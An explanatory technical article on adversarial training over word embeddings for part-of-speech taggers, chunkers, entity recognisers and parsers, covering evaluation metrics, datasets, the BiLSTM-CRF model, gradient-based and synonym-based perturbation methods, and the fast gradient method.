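# Adversarial training on word embeddings for taggers and parsers

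## Background on tagging, parsing and adversarial examples

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to its training examples and to slightly altered copies of them, with each alteration calculated to raise the model's error. In text models, the alteration is usually a small vector added to the word embeddings, which are the lists of real numbers that represent words at the model's input. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) introduced this form of the method to classify whole documents by topic or sentiment. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev, 2017) applied it to labelling single words. The method is still used, for example in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) to fine-tune pretrained models.

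Researchers claim that adversarial training improves both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered text, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on text that someone has changed, for instance by misspelling or replacing words. Scores on an ordinary test set measure only clean accuracy.

### Tasks and scores

Sequence labelling assigns a label to every token (a word or punctuation mark) in a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named entity recognition are all sequence labelling tasks. Dependency parsing is slightly different because the parser must link each word to another word. The table applies all four to *Mark Watney visited Mars*, a sentence Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) use to illustrate one of their systems in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*.

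| Token | Part of speech | Chunk | Entity | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | NNP (proper noun) | B-NP | B-PER | visited | subject |
| Watney | NNP | I-NP | I-PER | Mark | part of a name |
| visited | VBD (past-tense verb) | B-VP | O | root | root |
| Mars | NNP | B-NP | B-LOC | visited | object |
| . | . | O | O | visited | punctuation |

Chunks are short phrases that do not overlap. Roughly, a chunk is a phrase cut off after its main word, so a prepositional chunk is usually the preposition alone. The prefix B marks the first token of a chunk or entity, I marks a later token, and O marks a token outside any. In the dependency columns, every word has exactly one head, the word it depends on grammatically, and the main verb's head is an artificial root.

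Token accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of tokens. It suits part-of-speech tagging but misleads elsewhere. Suppose an entity recogniser labels *Mark* as the start of a person's name and then gives *Watney* the label O. Four of its five labels are right, an accuracy of 80%, yet it has found a person called Mark where the text has one called Mark Watney. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, rejected token accuracy for chunking because it tracks the quality of the chunks only loosely. Chunking and entity recognition use span F1 instead:

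$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of predicted spans that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true spans that the system found. A predicted span counts as correct only if its boundaries and type match a true span exactly. The recogniser above predicted two spans, got one right, and missed one of the two true spans, so its F1 is 50%.

Token accuracy also makes part-of-speech taggers look better than they are, because many tokens, such as punctuation marks, can have only one tag. The baseline tagger of Yasunaga and colleagues, trained without perturbation, labelled about 97.5% of tokens correctly in English newspaper text but tagged only 59% of sentences without an error. These errors matter for parsers that take predicted tags as input, since one wrong tag can spoil the analysis of a whole sentence.

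For dependency parsing, *Multi-Task Learning by using Contextualized Word Representations for Syntactic Parsing* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) and the labelled attachment score (LAS):

$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\text{tokens with the correct head}}{\text{all tokens}}, \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{tokens with the correct head and relation}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

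A parser that attaches *Mars* to *visited* but labels it as the subject scores 100% UAS and 80% LAS on the example. If the parser must split raw text into words, its words may not match the reference words. Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation* page therefore defines LAS as an F1 score, where the denominator is the number of words the parser produced for precision and the number of reference words for recall. When the words match, the two definitions give the same score.

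### The datasets

Most of the experiments on taggers use four collections of annotated text.

| Dataset | Task | Text | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Part-of-speech tagging, 45 tags | *Wall Street Journal* | Sections 0–18, 912,344 tokens | Sections 22–24, 129,654 tokens |
| CoNLL-2000 | Chunking, 11 chunk types | *Wall Street Journal* | Sections 15–18, 211,727 tokens | Section 20 |
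| CoNLL-2003 (English) | Entity recognition, 4 types | Reuters news | 203,621 tokens | 46,435 tokens |
| Universal Dependencies | Tagging (17 tags) and parsing | Many languages and genres | Varies by language | Varies by language |

The Penn Treebank sizes come from Ma and Hovy (2016), in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz used a script to derive the chunking data from the Penn Treebank's parse trees, so the two datasets are not independent samples of English, and results on both cover only one newspaper. For CoNLL-2003, annotators marked persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names by hand. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, took the English training stories from the end of August 1996 and the test stories from December of that year, so new names could have entered the news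 in the months between.

Universal Dependencies is an open project that annotates many languages under one scheme. Yasunaga and colleagues used the 27 languages in version 1.2 for which they had pretrained embeddings, and classed a language as low-resource if its training set had fewer than 60,000 tokens. The collection has since grown. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) counted 90 languages, and the project's *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for November 2025. The May 2026 release has 37.4 million tokens. Scores from different releases are therefore hard to compare, even for the same language.

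### The standard tagger

From about 2016 to 2020, the usual tagger was a BiLSTM-CRF. *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging* (Huang, Xu and Yu, 2015) was the first paper to apply one to the benchmark tagging datasets. Ma and Hovy, as well as Lample and colleagues, added components that process the spelling of each word.

The tagger first looks up a pretrained embedding for each word, typically 100 numbers long for English. Training then adjusts these embeddings. A small network also computes a second vector from the word's characters, which helps with suffixes, capital letters and words missing from the vocabulary. Ma and Hovy used a convolutional network for this, and Lample and colleagues used a recurrent one. The tagger joins the two vectors end to end and passes the resulting sequence to a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), which consists of two recurrent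 networks, one running left to right and the other right to left. Each has gates that control how much of the earlier context it keeps. Their combined output at position $i$ represents word $i$ in its context, and a further layer turns that output into a score $P_{i,t}$ for every possible tag $t$.

One could simply pick the best-scoring tag at each position. But tags constrain their neighbours: the inside of a person's name cannot follow the start of a location. A conditional random field (CRF) handles this by scoring the label sequence as a whole. It adds a learned table $A$, in which $A_{t,u}$ is the score for tag $u$ directly following tag $t$. For input vectors $x = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and a tag sequence $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$, with $y_0$ and $y_{n+1}$ as special start and end tags,

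$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{i,y_i} + \sum_{i=0}^{n} A_{y_i,\,y_{i+1}}$$

The probability of the sequence compares its score with those of all possible sequences $\tilde y$:

$$p(y \mid x;\theta) = \frac{\exp \text{score}(x,y)}{\sum_{\tilde y} \exp \text{score}(x,\tilde y)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the model. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct sequence,

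$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta) = \log \sum_{\tilde y} \exp \text{score}(x,\tilde y) - \text{score}(x,y)$$

A 20-word sentence with 45 tags has about $10^{33}$ possible sequences. Since $A$ links only adjacent tags, dynamic programming computes the sum in a number of steps proportional to $n$ times the square of the number of tags, here around 40,000. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best-scoring sequence in a similar number of steps. Adversarial training can use $L$ because it is one number for the whole sentence and has a gradient with respect to every word vector in it.

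Ma and Hovy measured what each layer contributes. A BiLSTM on word embeddings alone reached 96.93% tagging accuracy on the Penn Treebank and 87.00 F1 for named entities on CoNLL-2003. Adding character vectors raised these scores to 97.33% and 89.36, and adding a CRF layer raised them to 97.55% and 91.21. Replacing the pretrained embeddings with random starting values lowered the full model's entity F1 by more than ten points but its tagging accuracy by only 0.42 points. English tagging had so little room for improvement that the CRF layer added only 0.22 points, and a training method's gain of a few hundredths or tenths should be compared with that figure. The baseline already includes dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, so adversarial training has to add something beyond it.

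### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The idea of training on worst-case inputs comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, with changes that a person can hardly see, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Networks with a different architecture or a separate training set also misclassified many of these images, which suggests that the weakness does not come from one model's overfitting.

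They also tried training on such images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network got below 1.2% test error, compared with roughly 1.3% using carefully applied dropout. But finding each example was slow, and accuracy improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's layers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the procedure practical by replacing the search with a single gradient computation. They explain why such small changes do so much harm by considering a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. Each input moves by only $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has 784. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough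 to have the same weakness. A sentence represented by word embeddings has thousands of coordinates, so the same reasoning applies.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole enterprise into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that most raises the loss on a given example. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data $D$. For embeddings, $S$ is usually the set of vectors no longer than the perturbation size $\epsilon$. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it. Training for most taggers also departs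 from the formula by keeping the ordinary loss in the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this, giving the clean and perturbed examples equal weight.

### Regulariser or defence

Read as a regulariser, the objective discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. For logistic regression, where the inner problem does have an exact solution, Goodfellow and colleagues showed what this amounts to. With labels $y = \pm 1$, weights $w$, bias $b$ and a limit of $\epsilon$ on each input, the worst-case loss is

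$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\right)\right)$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Large weights thus carry a penalty, much as in ordinary weight decay. The difference is that the penalty sits inside the loss and fades once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin, whereas weight decay never lets up. If the limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation, as it does for most taggers, the length of $w$ takes the place of $\lVert w \rVert_1$. The test of this reading is clean accuracy.

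As a defence, the objective provides a security guarantee. If the inner maximum is small for an example, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the model on it. The guarantee covers only perturbations in $S$, and it is tested by measuring accuracy under attack. Against the strongest attacks they ran, Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy above 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

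Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training improved both clean accuracy and robustness on MNIST. It cut one network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.78%. Error on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though these images were generated by the same fast method as the training examples, and the network remained highly confident in its remaining mistakes. However, *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) notes that earlier work, mostly on images, often found that adversarial training made models more robust but worsened their performance on ordinary inputs.

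With text the pattern may be reversed. Miyato and colleagues propose their method only as a regulariser, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no actual word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that perturbing embeddings significantly improved sentiment classifiers' performance on ordinary text, while perturbing the input text itself, or augmenting the data beforehand, gave better protection against attacks. Taggers could differ from classifiers of whole texts, but the result is a reason to be careful with the word "robust" in the title of Yasunaga and colleagues' paper. Their experiments measure accuracy on unaltered test sets, including on rare words, and involve no attack on the text.

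### Other meanings of "adversarial"

Two techniques have names similar to adversarial training on word embeddings but are unrelated to it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data, and each improves against the other. In domain-adversarial training, an auxiliary classifier learns to predict a text's domain, such as newspapers or tweets, from a model's internal features, while the model learns features that make this prediction harder. The aim is for a tagger trained on one domain to work on another. Both techniques train two networks against each other, whereas adversarial training on word embeddings trains one network and adds a calculated vector to the embeddings.

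The names are easy to confuse because the other adversarial techniques have also been applied to tagging. Yasunaga and colleagues list "Part-of-speech tagging for Twitter with adversarial neural networks", a 2017 paper by Gui and colleagues, among uses of GANs for transfer learning, although its title suggests the method discussed here. They also distinguish adversarial evaluation, in which researchers alter the test data to expose a model's weaknesses without changing how it is trained.

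## Why word vectors are perturbed instead of words

An image is easy to perturb because each pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker, but words have no such intermediate values. A neural tagger receives each word as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary word, with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. Any two different words are exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so *visited* is as far from *visits* as it is from *Mars*, and the smallest possible change replaces a whole word. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings instead.

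An embedding can shift by any amount in any direction. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of word $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to it. Adding a small vector $r_i$ to each embedding changes the loss by approximately

$$L(v+r) - L(v) \approx \sum_i g_i^\top r_i$$

One backward pass, of the kind training already uses to update the model, gives every $g_i$. Among perturbations of the same total length, the one that points along the gradient makes the sum largest, so the method needs no search.

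Replacing words needs a search, because the harm from one replacement depends on the others. If each of $n$ words has $k$ options, including the original, there are $k^n$ possible sentences. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, at $6^{108}$, or about $10^{84}$. Even a 20-word sentence with six options per word has almost $4 \times 10^{15}$ versions. Practical attacks examine only a tiny fraction of the versions, usually by changing one word at a time, but they still run the model repeatedly. In the benchmark of Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a greedy attack called TextFooler queried an undefended classifier an average of 317 times per news article. Training would have to repeat such a search for every example in every pass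 over the data.

### Whether the labels stay correct

Training on a perturbed example makes sense only if its original label is still correct. No one can check this for a perturbed vector, since there is no text to read. Researchers therefore assume that a small enough shift doesn't change the correct label.

In the embeddings of Miyato and colleagues, *bad* was the third-nearest neighbour of *good* before adversarial training, because language-model pretraining places words with the same grammatical role close together. Adversarial training pushed *bad* down to 19th place, which means that the sentiment classifier learned to separate the two words. Moving *good* towards *bad* is risky for a sentiment classifier but harmless for a part-of-speech tagger, because both words are adjectives. The assumption that a small perturbation preserves the correct label is therefore probably safer in part-of-speech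 tagging than in sentiment classification, for which Miyato and colleagues introduced the method. It looks less safe in entity recognition than in part-of-speech tagging, because the names of people, places and companies often fill the same grammatical positions.

Changes to the text itself are riskier for taggers than for classifiers of whole texts. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) defines the permitted changes to a text $x$ with label $y$ as

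$$B(x,y) = \{(\tilde x, y) : \tilde x_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for all } i\}$$

where $S(x,i)$ contains word $i$ and its allowed replacements. In sentiment classification, $y$ is a single label such as "positive", and most synonyms preserve it. In tagging, $y$ is a sequence, and a replacement has to preserve the label of every word in the sentence.

Replacing a word in a sentence can change its correct parse. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, give the example *I am a writer*. Changing *am* to *fires* makes it ungrammatical, and even the corrected version, *I fire a writer*, has a different parse from the original. A gradient-based attack needs the correct parse to compute the loss, so it cannot take a second step until someone annotates the altered sentence. To train a parser on altered sentences, Han and colleagues ran two other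 parsers on them and kept only the sentences on which the two agreed.

Insertions and deletions also disturb the alignment between words and labels. Deleting *Mark* from *Mark Watney visited Mars* leaves four tokens, counting the full stop, but five entity labels. Deleting its label, B-PER, as well makes the counts match, but *Watney* then keeps the label I-PER even though it now begins the name. Perturbing the vector for *Mark* instead leaves all five tokens and their labels in place.

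How often a word substitution changes a tag depends on how the attacker chooses the replacement. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports on 2,130 single-word substitutions that fooled misinformation classifiers. An automatic tagger assigned the same tags before and after the substitution in only 43.8% of cases. One tag changed in another 40%, and two or more changed in the rest. Some of these differences must be tagger errors, and the attack was not designed to preserve tags. Still, reusing the original tags to train a tagger on the altered texts would introduce many wrong labels.

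Replacing one word can change the correct label of another. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, give an example in which the word *rackets* indicates that *Wilson* is an organisation. If *guidance* replaces *rackets*, the correct label for *Wilson* becomes person. A small shift in the vector for *rackets* leaves the text unchanged, so organisation remains the sensible label.

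The same thing happens with words that have two possible parts of speech. *Duck* is a noun in *We saw the duck* and a verb in *We saw them duck*. A standard embedding table has one vector for both uses, so the tagger has to rely on the neighbouring words. If a perturbation moves the vector for *the* a short way towards the vector for *them*, noun is still the right tag for *duck*. If it moves the vector all the way, the input becomes the embeddings of the other sentence and the training label is wrong. The gradient may well point this way, since the loss on the noun tag should rise as the input becomes more like a sentence where *duck* is a verb. Perturbing vectors therefore leaves the labelling problem in place, but makes it depend on the perturbation size $\epsilon$ relative to the distances between word vectors.

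### Perturbed vectors that match no word

The main objection to perturbing embeddings is that no attacker could enter the result as text. Someone who wants to fool a tagger can misspell a word or choose a different one, but cannot add 0.03 to one coordinate of its vector. Miyato and colleagues conceded this when they called their method "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary".

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, show that these perturbations have little to do with real words. In one example, a learner of English wrote *practise* instead of *play*. The word whose direction best matched the usual perturbation for *practise* was *UNFORTUNETELY*.

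This objection only slightly weakens the claim about clean accuracy. A regulariser has to stop the model's output from changing abruptly near the training examples, and the nearby points it uses don't have to be words. They do have to be well chosen, since Miyato and colleagues got better results from adversarial perturbations than from random noise. The objection is more serious for robust accuracy, because a model could resist every small shift in its embeddings and still fail when a real word changes. Several groups have therefore developed methods that lie between perturbing vectors and searching over words.

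### Gradient-guided swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, change the actual text but use the gradient to decide how. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ puts a 0 where the one-hot vector had a 1, and a 1 at the position for $b$. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = g_i^\top (v_b - v_a)$$

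The right-hand side follows because a model obtains its embeddings by multiplying one-hot vectors by the embedding table. A swap gets a high score if the step from the old embedding to the new one points in a similar direction to the gradient. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every possible swap at every position. To make $r$ changes, HotFlip uses a beam search that keeps the best $k$ candidates at each stage, which takes on the order of $kr$ passes. Testing every swap directly would multiply the number of passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet or vocabulary.

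Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly applied HotFlip to a classifier that reads news articles character by character and assigns them to one of four topics. They compared HotFlip with Miyato and colleagues' method, which they adapted to perturb character embeddings.

| Training | Error on unaltered text | Success rate of character-flip attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
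| With perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training had an advantage because the attack used the same kind of change, though with a stronger search. Perturbing the embeddings gave some protection, but much less. HotFlip training also gave the lowest error on unaltered text, so real changes to the text can work as a regulariser too.

Character changes rarely alter what a text means to a reader. In a test with human annotators, median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered articles. Word changes are more likely to alter the meaning, as when *good* becomes *bad*. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a word swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded function words and different forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two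 swaps made a sentiment classifier misclassify just 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

A tagger would need similar rules, and some would not be enough alone. The ban on function words prevents *the* from becoming *them*, but requiring the same part of speech would still let *guidance* replace *rackets*, since both are nouns. HotFlip's estimate is also less reliable for word swaps than for small shifts, because a gradient describes the loss near the original embedding and the new word's embedding may be far away. Dong and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the method often misses the replacement that raises the loss most.

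### Directions towards real words

Sato and colleagues keep the perturbation continuous but build it from directions that lead to existing words. For word $i$ in the sentence and word $k$ in the vocabulary, they define a direction of length one and take a weighted sum:

$$d_{ik} = \frac{v_k - v_i}{\lVert v_k - v_i \rVert_2}, \qquad r_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, d_{ik}$$

The method sets the weights $\alpha_{ik}$ with one gradient step, subject to a limit on their overall norm. At the original embeddings, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_{ik}$ is $g_i^\top d_{ik}$, which is HotFlip's score for swapping in word $k$ divided by the distance to that word. Computing directions between all pairs of words would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only the ten nearest neighbours of each word.

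One of their experiments was on grammatical error detection, a sequence labelling task in which the model marks each word in a learner's sentence as correct or incorrect. They trained a BiLSTM without a CRF layer on 28,731 sentences and measured $F_{0.5}$, a variant of $F_1$ that gives precision more weight than recall. The baseline scored 39.21, the unrestricted perturbation of Miyato and colleagues 42.28, and the restricted one 42.26. Adversarial training raised the score by about three points, and restricting the perturbations to point towards real words made almost no difference.

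Results on text classification were more mixed. The restriction reduced the error rate from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, but only from 6.12% to 6.08% on IMDB. On DBpedia, where the task is to categorise Wikipedia pages, the error rose from 0.92% to 0.99%, slightly above the baseline's 0.94%. Pointing perturbations towards real words can help regularisation, but it is not the reason embedding perturbation works.

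The main advantage of the restricted method is that people can see what a perturbation represents. For *practise* in the learner's sentence, the method pointed to *play*. This is easier to understand than *UNFORTUNETELY*, but *play* is also the correction, so a complete substitution would change the right label from "incorrect" to "correct". In a positive film review, the method likewise pointed from *better* to *worse*. Directions that raise the loss sometimes lead to words that need a different label, as with *the* and *them* above.

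Other substitutions were legitimate. Changing *about* to *more* in *I am not really satisfied about it* leaves an error in the sentence, but the model stopped marking it. Sato and colleagues produced such texts by finding the word with the largest perturbation in a sentence and replacing it with the word that the perturbation pointed to. They did not report accuracy under attack.

Their restriction still lets the model train on points that match no text, because a sum of ten directions generally ends somewhere between words, and a negative weight moves the vector away from a word. The objection about real attackers therefore applies here too.

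### Regions spanned by synonyms

Another approach is to change the shape of the region in which the perturbation can lie. Miyato and colleagues allow any vector up to length $\epsilon$, which makes the region a ball. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, instead use the convex hull of a word and its synonyms $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

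$$\hat v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j\, v(s_j), \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j = 1$$

This region contains every synonym and all mixtures of them. A model that was right everywhere in it would be right for every combination of listed synonyms. Training can only sample the region, so it doesn't guarantee this.

Zhou and colleagues draw the weights $\beta$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to one. They then take several gradient steps to find weights that give a higher loss. During training, they extend the region to include synonyms of synonyms. To make a prediction, the model combines its outputs for several random samples, 16 in the main experiments.

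An ordinary LSTM correctly classified 89.8% of unaltered IMDB reviews but none of those altered by a genetic attack, which combines and mutates synonym substitutions over many rounds. With Zhou and colleagues' method, accuracy was 88.2% on unaltered reviews and 77.2% under the attack. In a separate comparison, removing synonyms of synonyms from the method lowered accuracy under the attack by 45 points, and removing the gradient search lowered it by almost 35.

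Dong and colleagues use the same kind of region but find the weights by gradient search alone. They also penalise weights that are spread over many synonyms, which pushes the perturbed vector towards a single real word. They compared their method with several others, including one that encloses the synonyms in an axis-aligned box. The box allows provable bounds on the model's output, but much of it is far from any synonym. The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM on IMDB. PWWS is a greedy attack that replaces influential words with synonyms.

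| Training | Unaltered text | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around the embeddings | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| HotFlip, applied to words | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Convex hull of the synonyms | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

These figures support the objection to perturbing embeddings without regard to real words, because the ball gives the least protection of the four methods. Dong and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise accuracy under attack, which may be why the ball lowered clean accuracy here but improved it in Miyato and colleagues' experiments.

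With BERT, a pretrained transformer model, the hull raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. Researchers still use the method for comparison, as in *S-GBT* (2026), which also deals with text classification.

In these tests, however, the attacker and the defender used the same lists of synonyms. Li and colleagues removed this advantage in experiments with BERT on news topics. Under the TextFooler attack, Zhou and colleagues' method was 44.9% accurate with the attacker's list and 28.7% accurate with a different one. For Dong and colleagues' method, the figures were 39.0% and 28.2%. The undefended model was 19.1% accurate.

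Perturbing embeddings without any synonyms did better, provided the perturbations were large. Li and colleagues started from FreeLB, which builds each perturbation in several gradient steps. With FreeLB's usual limit on perturbation length, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.6%. When they removed the limit and took more steps, it rose to 51.5%. Clean accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.5% for the undefended model. However, accuracy under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model, fell from 43.9% to 41.8% with the larger perturbations.

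The objection is therefore weaker than the comparison by Dong and colleagues suggests. An attacker cannot enter a perturbed vector, but training on such vectors can still protect a model against word substitutions, including ones the defender did not list in advance.

It is uncertain how far this applies to taggers, because Li and colleagues tested only classifiers of whole texts. A news article about football is still about football if the vector for one word changes a lot. A similar change to the vector for *the* may change the correct tag for *duck*, so perturbations may need to be smaller for a tagger.

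Synonym regions would cause other problems for taggers. A list of synonyms for *duck* might include both *bird* and *crouch*, and no single part of speech would fit the region between them. *Watney* has no synonyms, so its region would be a single point and the name would receive no perturbation, although names are what an entity recogniser most needs to learn. Each language would also need its own list, a considerable obstacle for experiments like those of Yasunaga and colleagues on 27 languages. A perturbation limited only by its length needs only the embeddings and labels that a tagger already uses.

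## How the perturbation is computed and how large it is

Embedding-space adversarial training replaces the tagger's loss with a linear approximation to find a perturbation that raises the loss. The worst perturbation for this approximation has an exact formula. The approximation is accurate only near the original embeddings, so it works well only when the perturbation size $\epsilon$ is small.

### The fast gradient method

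Join all the embeddings of a sentence end to end into one vector $s$ with $D$ entries. Yasunaga and colleagues include the embeddings of the characters as well as those of the words. Let $\eta$ be the perturbation of the whole vector and $\hat\theta$ the current values of the model's parameters. The aim is to find

$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L(\hat\theta;\, s+\eta,\, y)$$

For the whole sentence vector, the linear approximation from the previous section is

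$$L(\hat\theta;\, s+\eta,\, y) \approx L(\hat\theta;\, s,\, y) + g^\top \eta, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(\hat\theta;\, s,\, y)$$

Only $g^\top \eta$ depends on the perturbation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most $\lVert g \rVert_2 \lVert \eta \rVert_2$, and so at most $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. It reaches this value when $\eta$ points in the direction of the gradient and has length $\epsilon$:

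$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon\, g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{predicted increase in loss} = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$$

This is the fast gradient method (FGM). The original version by Goodfellow and colleagues limits each coordinate of the perturbation separately instead of its total length. The best perturbation then shifts every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so it is called the fast gradient sign method.

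As an example, take the two-word sentence *They duck*, with two numbers per embedding, and suppose the gradient is $g = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 1.2)$. The first two entries belong to *They* and the last two to *duck*. The length of the gradient is

$$\lVert g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 0 + 1.44} = 1.3$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, FGM multiplies each entry by $0.2/1.3$:

$$\eta \approx (0.046,\, -0.062,\, 0,\, 0.185)$$

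The predicted increase in the loss is $0.2 \times 1.3 = 0.26$. A perturbation of the same length that used only the signs of the gradient would move three coordinates by 0.115 each and raise the loss by about 0.22.

The true increase differs from 0.26 because the loss is curved. The largest neglected term grows with the square of $\epsilon$, so doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the predicted increase but roughly quadruples the error. The FGM perturbation has length $\epsilon$ for every sentence, however small the gradient. If the tagger already labels a sentence correctly with near certainty, the gradient is small and the predicted increase is close to zero.

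### Why the parameters stay fixed

The hat on $\hat\theta$ means that the method treats the parameters as constants while computing $\eta$, because $\eta$ is meant to be the worst perturbation for the current model. Miyato and colleagues also use the constant copy to prevent gradients from flowing back through the construction of $\eta$ during the later parameter update.

That second use leaves something out. Since $\eta$ depends on the gradient, and the gradient depends on the parameters, changing $\theta$ would change the perturbation too. The full derivative of the perturbed loss with respect to one parameter $\theta_j$ is

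$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} + \left(\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\eta L(\theta;\, s+\eta,\, y)$$

The second term is omitted in training because it requires the derivative of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Omitting it does little harm if the linear approximation is good. The length of $\eta$ is always $\epsilon$, so a change in $\theta_j$ can only rotate $\eta$, and $\partial\eta/\partial\theta_j$ is perpendicular to $\eta$. If the gradient at the perturbed point still has the direction of $\eta$, its product with $\partial\eta/\partial\theta_j$ is zero.

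Mądry and colleagues justify the same step with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth, the theorem makes it valid to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take the ordinary gradient with respect to the parameters. They acknowledge that their image networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and the maxima they find are only approximate. The procedure still consistently reduced the worst-case loss. A BiLSTM-CRF with a recurrent character network is smooth, but the maximum found by FGM is still approximate.

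Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiable perturbations on images, so that training could account for how the perturbation would change with the parameters. The regularising effect was much weaker, perhaps because the network could resist those perturbations more easily.

### One training step

Training on a batch of sentences with FGM proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings, normalise them and join them into $s$.
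2. Run the tagger on $s$ and compute the clean loss $L(\theta; s, y)$.
3. Run a backward pass. This gives the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the parameters, which the program stores, and the gradient $g$ with respect to $s$.
4. Compute $\eta = \epsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ for each sentence and treat it as a constant.
5. Run the tagger on $s + \eta$ and compute the perturbed loss with the same labels $y$.
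6. Run a second backward pass to get the gradient of the perturbed loss with respect to the parameters.
7. Update the parameters using the gradient of the mixed loss:

$$\tilde L = \gamma\, L(\theta;\, s,\, y) + (1-\gamma)\, L(\theta;\, s+\eta,\, y)$$

Although $\eta$ is constant in the last two steps, $s$ is not, so the perturbed loss also trains the embeddings.

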